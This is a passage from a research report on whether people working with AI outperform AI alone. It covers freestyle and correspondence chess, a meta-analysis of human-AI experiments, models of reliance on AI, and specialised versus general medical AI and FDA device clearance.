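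*Grounded Scaling* (2026) proposes a more technical test, predicting that agents will improve suddenly once their surroundings let them check their own work reliably, as Lean does for proofs. Under this test, a smooth rise in their success rate as such checks improve would instead support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A sudden improvement would be less decisive against that view than the paper suggests, since agents could get much better at tasks while companies still took years to use them.

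Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to expect them to be near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that people's abilities come largely from their tools, which keep improving, and that much of what decides an election is unpredictable for anyone. They think enough computation gives a machine a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting.

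## Chess: the rise and decline of the human and machine team

Machines now have a decisive advantage in chess, but for a time a person with a machine beat either alone. The claim that such teams are stronger usually comes from chess.

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he tried playing with a computer's help, in a format he called "advanced chess". He and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played six games in León, Spain, each using a PC running an engine, which is a program that searches for the best move. The players could use the engines to avoid tactical blunders and concentrate on strategy. Kasparov recalled in a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books that the match ended 3–3, although he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. He concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in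 calculation.

The match had only six games, and every player was a human and engine team, so it could not show whether the teams were better than an engine or a human alone.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

Chess players call a team of a human and a machine a centaur. The first good test of these teams came in 2005, when the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any kind of help. Grandmasters entered with computers, and some engines played alone.

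Teams did much better than engines alone. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005). Two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer with up to 32 processors, had already been eliminated. The only engine to reach the quarter-finals by itself lost to a grandmaster using a weaker machine.

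The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) notes that some grandmasters in the event were rated about 1,000 points above them. Under the standard rating formula, a player without help who is rated that far below an opponent should score about one point in 300 games.

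### What the people contributed

Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked three or fewer moves to consider, based on their own experience or on where the engines' choices matched. Each then explored different continuations, and they compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They had studied how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position, so they had some idea which one to trust when the evaluations differed.

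They also prepared their openings thoroughly. In the final they met the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from a strong colleague and computers. After two draws they chose an opening that Stephen had tested in hundreds of engine games, and they correctly guessed Dobrov's reply. On move 16 Stephen played an idea he had found in a correspondence game, and by then the pair had more time on their clock than at the start. Seven moves later they rejected nearly all their engines' top choice for a move that disrupted Dobrov's only sensible plan. They won that game and drew the next.

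People could also direct an engine's search. An engine examines moves and replies only to a certain depth, so it can miss a threat just beyond that depth. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) describes a 2007 game in which a team attacked a 32-processor engine with a plan that depended on giving up a rook for a less valuable knight several moves later. While the engine could still have defended, its search did not extend far enough to include the sacrifice. Two or three moves later the search reached it, and the engine resigned.

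Dagh Nielsen, who won a freestyle event in March 2007, ran the same engine on two computers. One searched a single line as deeply as possible while the other compared two to four alternatives. In Nickel's *Freestyle Chess* (2007), Nielsen says knowing one engine's weak points gives a considerable advantage, and he doubts that a second or third engine would help much.

### Was it the process?

Kasparov famously concluded from the 2005 result that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong player with a machine and an "inferior process".

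The tournament is good evidence that the best teams were then stronger than the best machines, but weaker evidence about how much process mattered. The amateurs beat Dobrov 2½–1½, so a single win decided the final, and that win owed a lot to preparation for one opponent. Also, nobody tested the same players with different methods.

In July 2007 Nickel published freestyle ratings for 118 entrants that had played at least 15 games. Cramton and Stephen's team, which won in 2005, was 33rd after 65 games, ahead of at least five grandmasters but well behind the leaders. They were therefore good at freestyle chess but not exceptional, and Kasparov was right that a grandmaster's skill did not guarantee success. Anson Williams, a telecommunications engineer with no chess rating, led the team that came second in March 2007.

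Krakowski, Luger and Raisch found a similar pattern when they compared ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) summarises their finding that once engines were strong enough, ordinary chess ability predicted success less well, and skill at choosing and configuring engines mattered more.

### The shrinking human share

Engines soon did well in freestyle events without help, although their progress was uneven.

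| Event | Winner | Best result by an engine alone |
|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | Two amateurs with three computers | Quarter-final |
| April 2006 | A team built around Hydra | Third |
| June 2007 | Vasik Rajlich, author of the engine Rybka, and his wife Iweta | Sixth |
| 2017 | An engine called Zor | First |

The 2006 event gave players less time. *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2006) reports that the organisers planned to slow the next one down so that people could "play a more constructive role". *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half the entrants in the qualifying stage a year later let their engines play automatically, and that the 32-processor engine finished first in that stage. Three weeks later it came sixth in the final, where its opponents knew what they would face and had had time to prepare.

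Teams took the first four places in that final, but the result was a less clear success for people than it appears. The player in fourth place, half a point behind the winners, intervened in only two of his nine games and let his engine play the other seven alone.

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared the quality of the moves played by freestyle entrants and by computers. He used a stronger engine, released in 2013, to check 850 performances from the freestyle events of 2005–2008 and almost as many by computers from those years. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the newer engine's choices, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'.

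This suggests that people added something before 2009, but not much. Many freestyle entrants were engines playing alone, which would hide some of the human contribution. The comparison could also overstate that contribution, because it measures agreement with a later engine rather than wins.

By November 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, who had used freestyle chess as a model for future work, saw signs that people might no longer be adding anything (Marginal Revolution, *What are humans still good for?*). Williams's team still won a 30-player event the following spring. But Molina, who took part, writes in *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014) that reaching the top depended on beating the weakest entrants, and that blunders and missed games affected the results more than other reports admitted. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that software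 has since taken over even the job of choosing between engines.

### Correspondence chess

People should have the best chance of helping an engine in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and all the top players use them.

The 32nd world championship final ran from June 2020 to October 2022. *32nd iccf wc statistics* reports that 119 of its 136 games were draws and that one player lost 13 of the other 17. Excluding that player's games, 116 of 120 were draws, or 97%. In the next final, the first 55 games to finish were all draws, according to *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023).

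Jon Edwards won the 32nd final on a tie-break with two wins and 14 draws, and one win came from an opponent's clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards describes earlier games, one of them in 2017, that he won by finding opening moves the engines of the time had missed. He thinks neural-network engines have since eliminated most such chances. The main hope left, he thinks, is to manoeuvre patiently for a small advantage in a blocked position.

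His best example from the final shows how little that may achieve. Against Sergey Osipov, he devised a four-step plan to lure a pawn down the board and then attack on the other side. The pawn moved as he wanted at first, but he calculated that the remaining steps would take more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, which lets either player claim a draw. He tried another plan, and the game was still drawn.

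Even when the draw rate is high, people may still be contributing better plans that no longer change the result because engines defend so well. Suppose a person's help gives a team a 3% chance of winning and a 1% chance of losing, with draws in the other 96% of games. The team would score 51% on average instead of 50%, but it would need about 400 games for that advantage to reach twice the standard error, and each player in a championship final plays only 16.

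The ICCF has reason to look for ways around the problem. A contributor to Uski's discussion thread *ICCF tries to value draws* describes an experimental tournament that starts from unbalanced openings, as engine contests already do.

### Evidence and repetition

Claims that human and machine teams can beat the best chess computers have outlasted the results that supported them. Kasparov said in 2017 that a team with the right operator could still do it, and in 2018 the writer James Bridle claimed that an average player with an average computer could. *Effective Generative AI* (2024) quotes Kasparov's sentence about process to support human and algorithm teams in general. None of these sources adds a new result to those from the 2005 tournament, so they shouldn't count as separate evidence.

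Ciancarini and Pareschi reviewed 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found only seven that evaluated whether people and AI complement each other. No one appears to have published a match between a current engine and the same engine paired with a person, with equal hardware and time.

The closest substitute is a simulation in *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024). It paired Maia, a network that imitates strong amateur players, with Leela, which learned only by playing against itself. Whenever the two suggested different moves, a "manager" chose between them. The team played 1,000 games against another engine, with half a point for a draw.

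| Player or manager | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team, with a strong engine as manager | 50% at best |
| Team, with a manager trained on the pair's results | 54% |
| Team, with an "oracle" that simulated how each choice would turn out | 80% |

The two partners were about equally strong here, and the team clearly beat both. The trained manager did better than the strong engine, even though its input included the position but not the suggested moves. Identifying when each partner was reliable evidently mattered more than extensive chess knowledge.

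Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger versions. For both practical managers, the gain shrank with the first stronger version and disappeared with the later ones. The oracle still gained, so the weaker partner was still sometimes right when the stronger one was wrong, but neither practical manager could tell when. In other kinds of work, whether a person can improve a machine's results also depends on whether someone can tell when the person is right and the machine is wrong.

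The simulation leaves out much of what freestyle players did, including preparing openings and directing engine searches. The strong engine would have scored 94% by ignoring both partners and playing its own moves. A team can therefore outperform each of its members and still be a poor choice for anyone who could use a better machine.

### How long the period lasted

Chess suggests that people lead at first, then teams of people and machines, and finally machines alone do as well as the teams or better. avturchin's *Gwern about centaurs* (2018) quotes Branwen's prediction that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years, because the human soon becomes a liability.

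The dates in chess are roughly consistent with this but depend on the format. In freestyle events, teams had a clear lead in 2005, observers doubted that lead by 2013, and an engine won in 2017. In correspondence chess, Edwards was still finding winning ideas of his own in 2017, which suggests that people can keep contributing for more years in formats that give them more time to think.

The period also began long after machines had overtaken most players. Collins writes in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* that Kasparov thought computers were already better than all but the top 5% of people in 1977. Cramton and Stephen improved the results of the 2005 engines even though they could not have beaten those engines themselves, so a person can be weaker than a machine and still be useful to it.

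### Applying the result to other work

One reader of Branwen's prediction objected that it is hard to generalise from a game with limited options and no hidden information to everything people do. Branwen replied that Cowen and Kasparov had encouraged that generalisation when chess seemed to favour teams. This is a fair answer to people who cite only the 2005 tournament, but it doesn't refute the objection.

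Chess has fixed rules, a given goal and unambiguous results. An engine can play millions of games against itself and learn from every result, but a law firm cannot run the same merger a million times. A chess engine also has all the information about the position that its human teammates have. In an office, though, a manager may know that a customer is about to cancel an order, or may decide that the company should pursue a different goal. The most decisive human contribution in the 2005 final also went beyond the position on the board, because Cramton and Stephen guessed what a particular opponent would play.

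Unlike most work, chess also limits how much skill can improve the result. Once both sides defend well enough, they draw, and more skill makes no difference. A better drug or a cheaper factory would be worth having however good the existing ones are, so a small human contribution could remain valuable for longer than it did in chess.

But the clear results in chess also made it easier to notice that humans were contributing less. Freestyle players could see from tournament tables that engines were doing as well without them. A law firm whose partners correct an AI's drafts has no such table, so to find out whether the corrections help, it would need judges to compare corrected and uncorrected drafts without knowing which were which.

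## A review of 106 experiments on people working with AI

Outside chess, researchers usually need experiments to find out whether a person improves on an AI's results. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 of these experiments in a meta-analysis published in Nature Human Behaviour in October 2024. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, so the experiments showed augmentation but not synergy.

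To qualify, a study had to measure how well the person did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together, and give enough detail to calculate how much the results varied. Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases for studies from January 2020 to June 2023 and checked papers that cited, or were cited by, the ones they accepted. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. Their first draft had covered 25 papers, all from 2021, and Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* shows that they widened the search after referees criticized it.

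Many experiments tested several versions of an AI or scored people in more than one way, so the 106 experiments gave 370 results.

### Combining the results

One experiment might report the percentage of correct answers and another a mark out of seven. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to a measure called Hedges' g:

g ≈ (team's average score − average score of the person or AI alone) ÷ standard deviation

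The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary. If it is 10 percentage points and the team scores 2.3 points less than the AI alone, g is −0.23, before a small correction for experiments with few participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The meta-analysis used a model that separates three sources of variation: chance, differences among results from the same experiment, and differences between experiments. A simple average would give too much weight to experiments that reported many results.

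| Comparison | Results | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | 370 | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 121 | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| The same, for decisions | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
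| The same, for creating content | 34 | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The results varied a lot around the average. In 140 of the 315 results for decisions scored by accuracy (44%), the team did better than both the person alone and the AI alone. This kind of synergy was fairly common, but a manager who knew nothing else about a task would still have done better to expect a loss.

The comparison is also slightly biased against teams. When a person and an AI are about equally good, one will score higher by chance, and the method compares the team with that higher score. But this probably explains little of the loss when the AI was clearly better.

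"Decisions" here means choosing from a set of options or giving a number, and creating content means producing something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often needs an idea from the person and a lot of routine detail that the AI can fill in. In most decision experiments, the person and the AI both did the whole task, and the person then chose between their answers.

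### Fake hotel reviews

In one of the experiments, people tried to distinguish real reviews of Chicago hotels from fake ones. Alone, they were right 55% of the time, little better than chance. The AI was right 73% of the time, and people who saw its answers were right 69% of the time. The AI's help made people more accurate, but they would have done better still by accepting all its answers.

The researchers scripted the AI's answers to control where it went wrong. Each person judged 30 reviews. The AI was right about 19 of 20 ordinary reviews, but only two of five very short ones and one of five with more than three exclamation marks. Some people received a warning about the AI's accuracy whenever one of these difficult reviews came up, and the 69% appears to be their score. They did not judge the difficult reviews significantly better with the warnings, but they accepted the AI's answers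 more often on ordinary reviews, where it was nearly always right.

The same researchers ran the experiment with photographs of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and the two together scored 90%. Malone explains in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better than the AI at a task are probably better at knowing when to trust it. But people who saw the AI's answers without warnings were worse at telling two kinds of woodpecker apart than people who had no AI.

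### When correcting an AI helps

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the AI made a suggestion and a person took the final decision. A simple model shows when this arrangement is worthwhile. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*. The person corrects a share *r* of its errors and spoils a share *w* of its right answers. The team's accuracy is then

*p*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *p*)*r*

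The team does better than the AI alone only if the person corrects more answers than they spoil, that is, if (1 − *p*)*r* is greater than *pw*. As the AI improves, it leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil, so *r* has to be a larger multiple of *w*. The last column of the table shows the result for a person who always corrects 40% of errors and spoils 10% of right answers.

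| AI's accuracy alone | *r* must be more than | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 × *w* | 70% |
| 80% | 4 × *w* | 80% |
| 90% | 9 × *w* | 85% |
| 95% | 19 × *w* | 87.5% |
| 99% | 99 × *w* | 89.5% |

The person spots errors equally well in every row, but the team falls from 10 points above the AI to 9.5 points below it.

For the fake reviews, *r* had to be more than 2.75 times *w*. If people corrected 40% of the AI's errors, for example, they must have spoiled about 20% of its right answers to end up at 69%. In the bird task, they must have corrected at least 62% of its errors, even if they spoiled none of its right answers.

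The model treats *r* and *w* as fixed, but a better AI may make errors that are harder to spot, and people may check it less carefully. It also assumes that the AI gives one answer, which the person then accepts or changes. In a conversation, the person can get the AI to change its own answer. Someone can also combine separate answers from people and AI systems, which works for medical diagnosis because the two make different mistakes, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. The model's largest omission is that a person and an AI can divide the work.

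### Dividing the work

Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their four results averaged +0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the average is weak evidence about division of labour in general. In the most successful example with images, an AI learned to predict which ones a person would classify better and passed those to the person. Together they scored 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another experiment, people edited summaries drafted by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

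*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested the idea on a much larger scale. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the internet and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers used the answers of 1,501 people to predict which arrangements would work best, then tested five of them in a second experiment with 80,000 judgements. The table gives four of the five and the AI's own score.

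| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide after seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when it is confident; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI decides when it is confident; people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

The first three rows show the same pattern as the meta-analysis, with AI advice helping people but leaving them slightly behind the AI. Dividing the statements between people and the AI produced synergy. The gain over the AI alone was only 1.6 points, but it was too consistent to be due to chance. In the best arrangement, the AI decided whenever it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%. People were more useful for the remaining statements. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, for example, people were right 62% of the time.

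This division also cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20, counting statements the AI decided as zero. Showing people the AI's estimate for the uncertain cases added almost nothing. For this task, deciding who should handle each statement mattered much more than giving people advice.

That approach needs a reliable signal of who is likely to be right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) tested several automatic rules for choosing between a person's answer and an AI's. On one set of 717 items, no rule beat the better AI's solo score of 53.4%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either the person or the AI had it would have scored 70.4%. People and AI evidently got different items right, but the rules couldn't reliably identify whose answer was correct. The simulated chess teams had the same problem when the weaker partner was occasionally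 right.

### Reviews and experiments with generative AI

Few of the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis used generative AI, and 65 of the 370 results came from a pretend AI whose answers the researchers chose. Average synergy rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to +0.11 in those from 2023, and creative tasks, which suit generative AI, looked promising. Both findings gave some reason to expect better results from newer systems.

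The average has not improved since the 2024 review. AutoAnalysis, the 2026 review of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers almost none of the same studies. It found augmentation of +0.53 and synergy of −0.35, with a confidence interval for synergy from −0.52 to −0.18. This interval overlaps with the earlier one, so teams have not necessarily become worse. The synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to −0.20 without eight unusual ones.

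Teams had better results on both measures in experiments where they divided the work. This is only weak support for Agarwal and colleagues' finding, because those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways and the review looked for many such patterns at once.

An AI from another developer checked samples of the AutoAnalysis agents' work. It agreed with 90% of their decisions on which abstracts to keep and 83% on which papers to include. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers it checked. Delay may be a larger problem than errors, because the review accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which can take a year or more to appear. Many of the experiments therefore probably used models much weaker than today's.

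*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), another review, also concludes that people tend to worsen decisions where the AI is already stronger, unless the collaboration is carefully designed. It relies heavily on the 2024 meta-analysis, so it adds little independent evidence.

The best evidence for synergy comes from a study of people talking to AI models. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People answered some questions alone and others while talking to one of two models. Alone, they were right 55.5% of the time. GPT-4o scored 71% alone, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 39%. Working with GPT-4o improved people's results by an estimated 24 points, enough to beat the model alone, and even working with Llama improved them by 16 points.

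People also did better on questions the AI could not answer alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and an explanation but could not reply. They did better than people working alone where the AI was right, and worse on every question it got wrong.

Conversation therefore seems to avoid some of the losses that come with one-way advice. But a person who asks follow-up questions also gives the model more chances to find the answer, so some of the gain might disappear if the AI could make several attempts when working alone. Both models also date from 2024, and a current frontier model would leave people far fewer errors to correct.

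The people who worked best with AI were not always those who did best alone. Differences in solo ability explained at most 62% of the variation in how well people did with AI. People who were good at working out what the AI knew did better with it, but were no better at solving problems by themselves. An employer who tests candidates for AI-assisted jobs without AI could therefore overlook some of the best ones.

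### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People over-rely on an AI when they accept its wrong answers, which means a low *r* in the model above. They under-rely on it when they reject its right answers, which means a high *w*, and the same person can do both.

Agarwal and colleagues mainly found that people relied on GPT-4o too little. When its estimates were confident, people would have done better to follow them. They gave roughly the right weight to its estimates but too much to their own information. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was certain than when it was 50%, so they checked less but still overruled it too often.

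Researchers have put much of their effort into explanations, with disappointing results. In the 2024 meta-analysis, teams did no better when the AI explained its answer or stated its confidence. AutoAnalysis found more augmentation with explanations but did not establish that they were the cause. A good explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong answers, while links to sources helped people tell them apart.

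Checking also has to be easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An answer is easy to check if the AI points to the relevant clause in a contract, but checking three paragraphs of legal reasoning may take as much effort as working out the answer unaided. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that people are also more likely to engage with an explanation if they stand to gain from it.

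Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer, for instance by having them commit to their own first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such methods, lists cognitive forcing and second opinions among those with positive effects, but finds that several others had no effect or made reliance worse. However, three versions of cognitive forcing failed to reduce bias in an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

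Warnings can reduce over-reliance without improving judgement. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a trial with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the AI generated with low confidence, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have.

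The override model shows how such a remedy can backfire. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a person corrects 30% of its errors but changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. The team is then right 91.2% of the time. Now suppose a warning makes the person more suspicious, and they correct 50% of the errors but spoil 5% of the right answers. This sharply reduces over-reliance but lowers the team's accuracy to 90.5%. The warning would look like a success in a trial that measured only how often people accepted wrong answers.

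### Rare and expensive errors

A referee for Nature Human Behaviour objected that the main reason to keep people involved in high-stakes decisions is to prevent rare but serious errors, which average accuracy doesn't capture. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that this may justify involving a person even if the AI is more accurate on average, and they recommend measures that account for the severity of each kind of error.

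The difference can be very large. In an invented example, an AI approves 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. A reviewer stops 30 of the fraudulent payments but delays 495 good ones. Accuracy falls from 99% to about 94%, so by the usual test the reviewer has made the results worse. But if each fraudulent payment costs the bank $10,000 and each delay costs $50, the reviewer saves $300,000 and causes only $24,750 in delays. Before the reviewer's wages, the bank gains if the reviewer stops at least three of the 100 fraudulent payments.

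It is harder to establish whether people catch such errors, especially if they check less carefully when an AI seems reliable. If an AI is wrong once in 100 cases and each participant judges 30, fewer than a third of participants would see an error and have the chance to correct it.

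## Medicine: specialised models, general models and the people who use them

Doctors face a more serious version of the bank's fraud problem, because one missed cancer can do more harm than hundreds of unnecessary checks. Medicine is also a good field for comparing kinds of AI. Developers have trained specialised medical models since 2022 and can test them on standard exams, and researchers have run randomised trials of doctors and patients using AI.

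### Med-PaLM and Medprompt

In December 2022 Google announced Med-PaLM, a general model it had adapted to medicine. It was the first AI to pass MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. General and specialised models then alternately held the top score.

| System | Date | Kind of model | MedQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM | December 2022 | Specialised | 67% |
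| GPT-4 | March 2023 | General | 81% |
| Med-PaLM 2 | May 2023 | Specialised | 86.5% |
| GPT-4 with Medprompt | November 2023 | General | 90.2% |
| o1-preview | November 2024 | General | 96% |

Medprompt is a way of asking questions that Microsoft researchers developed to find out how well GPT-4 could do without medical training. It leaves the model's weights alone and works as follows:

1. Software searches a collection of practice questions for the five most similar to the new one.
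2. It shows GPT-4 those five, each with a chain of reasoning that GPT-4 wrote earlier and that led to the right answer.
3. It asks the new question several times with the answer options in a different order, because models tend to favour certain positions, and takes the most common answer.

GPT-4 with Medprompt made 27% fewer mistakes than Med-PaLM 2. Medprompt still needed medical practice questions with answers, but not a specialised medical model. A year later o1-preview, the early version of the reasoning model that overtook Harvey's system in law, did even better without Medprompt.

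### Medical models against their own base models

In 2024 Jeong and colleagues compared a range of open-weight medical models with the general models they were built from, a comparison the science benchmark SEE did not include. When given three worked examples first, the medical models did clearly better in 12% of comparisons and clearly worse in 38%, with no clear difference in the rest.

*Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) tested 17 models small enough for a hospital to run itself. Canadian hospitals have a particular reason to do so, because privacy rules make it difficult to send patient records to an outside company. In 2023, Alberta's health service told its staff not to enter confidential information into unapproved programs such as ChatGPT. The table shows Meta's Llama 3, a medical version of it, and Microsoft's Phi-3-small, the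 best general model on all three tests.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Medical Llama 3 8B | Phi-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge (MedMCQA) | 57.5% | 53.7% | 60.4% |
| Patient scenarios (MedQA) | 59.7% | 57.2% | 63.9% |
| Research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 74.8% | 74.0% | 77.6% |

Medical training seems to have made Llama slightly worse, although the gap on research abstracts is small enough to be due to chance. The study's broader finding, that general models as a group beat medical ones, has weaker support because its eight medical models included two that were not meant to answer exam questions. One was for simplifying text, and the other was for picking out medical terms, mainly in Chinese.

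Medical models have not done much better than general ones at a harder skill, judging whether a published study supports its conclusions. *CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) takes 534 questions about 37 scientific articles from French exams for sixth-year medical students. One question asks for the main limitation of a trial of blood plasma for Covid-19. Each question has five options, any number of which may be right. Several general models matched or beat their medical versions, and no model of either kind chose exactly the right options on more than half of the questions.

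That result sounds worse than it is because a question counts only if the model judges every option correctly, and Harvey's all-pass test for legal agents is similarly strict. A model that judges each option correctly 87% of the time, independently of the others, gets all five right on only about half of the questions (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.5). The models had the most trouble with statistics and the limitations of studies, where knowing more medicine may not help much.

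General models have also done well against the finished products that hospitals usually buy. In December 2025, Vishwanath and colleagues gave 1,000 test items to two commercial tools for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, and to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The general models did better overall, and GPT-5 did best. The commercial tools gave less complete answers and took less account of context. However, both commercial tools are designed to answer from medical literature that a doctor can check, and the scores may not reflect that advantage.

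Training a model on medical material probably adds so little because most of that material is published. General models already learn from journals, textbooks and exam questions, but they had not learned from the judgements that Bridgewater used to train its model. A hospital's own records and decisions would be more like Bridgewater's data.

### A general model that consults specialists

These comparisons all use text. For heart traces and scans, purpose-built networks have a stronger claim, for the same reason as in weather forecasting. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, combined both kinds of model in a system for heart patients called HetMedAgent:

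1. A general model reads the patient's history and decides which specialist networks to use.
2. One network reads the electrical trace of the heart and another reads the ultrasound. Each puts its finding into words, with a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. Software measures how much each finding conflicts with the others and gives it a weight in proportion to confidence × (1 − conflict).
4. A general model reads the history and the weighted findings, then proposes a decision with its reasons.
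5. If the networks are unsure or disagree, or the reasoning is incoherent, the case goes to a clinician.

Suppose three networks have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and conflict scores of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. Their weights are 41%, 36% and 23%, so the third counts for least even though it is as confident as the first. The method needs at least three networks because with only two, the conflict scores are always equal and can't show which network is wrong.

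The table shows how each system performed without a clinician. A score of 1 means the system always ranks a patient who has the condition above one who doesn't, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| System | Risk | Cause of disease | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron, the best medical language model tested | 0.801 | 0.723 | 0.673 |
| MedAgents, the best rival system of several agents | 0.823 | 0.751 | 0.692 |
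| HetMedAgent | 0.866 | 0.801 | 0.727 |

Wang and Hu's team also found that the combination did significantly better than either general or specialist models alone. Their conclusion that specialist models are irreplaceable goes further than the evidence. The experiments support using a specialist to read heart traces now, but a later general model could learn to read them as well. Meditron is also a weak comparison, since it dates from 2023.

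### Why regulators clear devices for a stated use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI medical devices it has authorised. The list had 1,614 entries after the September 4, 2026 update, and 76% of them were in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that the agency authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year. *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) links radiology's lead to how well deep learning works on images.

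Nearly all these devices have a narrow purpose because of how approval works. A company states an intended use, such as flagging suspected bleeding on head scans of adults, and tests the device for that use. The FDA then judges whether the evidence supports it. AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the agency as saying its review considers whether the people studied were diverse enough for the intended use.

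Most companies also use a regulatory route that favours devices similar to existing ones. Of the 1,247 devices on the FDA's list in July 2025, 96% had 510(k) clearance, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. To get this clearance, a company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, with the same intended use. Each narrow device the FDA clears can therefore make the next one easier to clear, but a model that can answer any medical question has no equivalent already on the market.

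Testing also gets more expensive with every use a company adds. If a device catches 90 of 100 true cases of a condition, the margin of error on that 90% is about six percentage points either way. A device for 14 conditions would need 1,400 true cases, 100 for each, for the same precision. If a condition appears in one scan in 200, finding 100 cases takes about 20,000 scans, unless the company deliberately collects scans of patients who have it. Nobody could test a general model this way on everything a doctor might ask it.

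Companies are nevertheless making their devices broader. One FDA-cleared product now checks a single CT scan for 14 conditions, according to Blake's *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (2026). Another company, a2z Radiology AI, won clearance in September for software that flags ten findings on scans of the abdomen and pelvis, while its earlier product flagged seven (Imaging Technology News, *a2z Radiology AI Expands Abdomen-Pelvis CT Triage Portfolio*, 2026).

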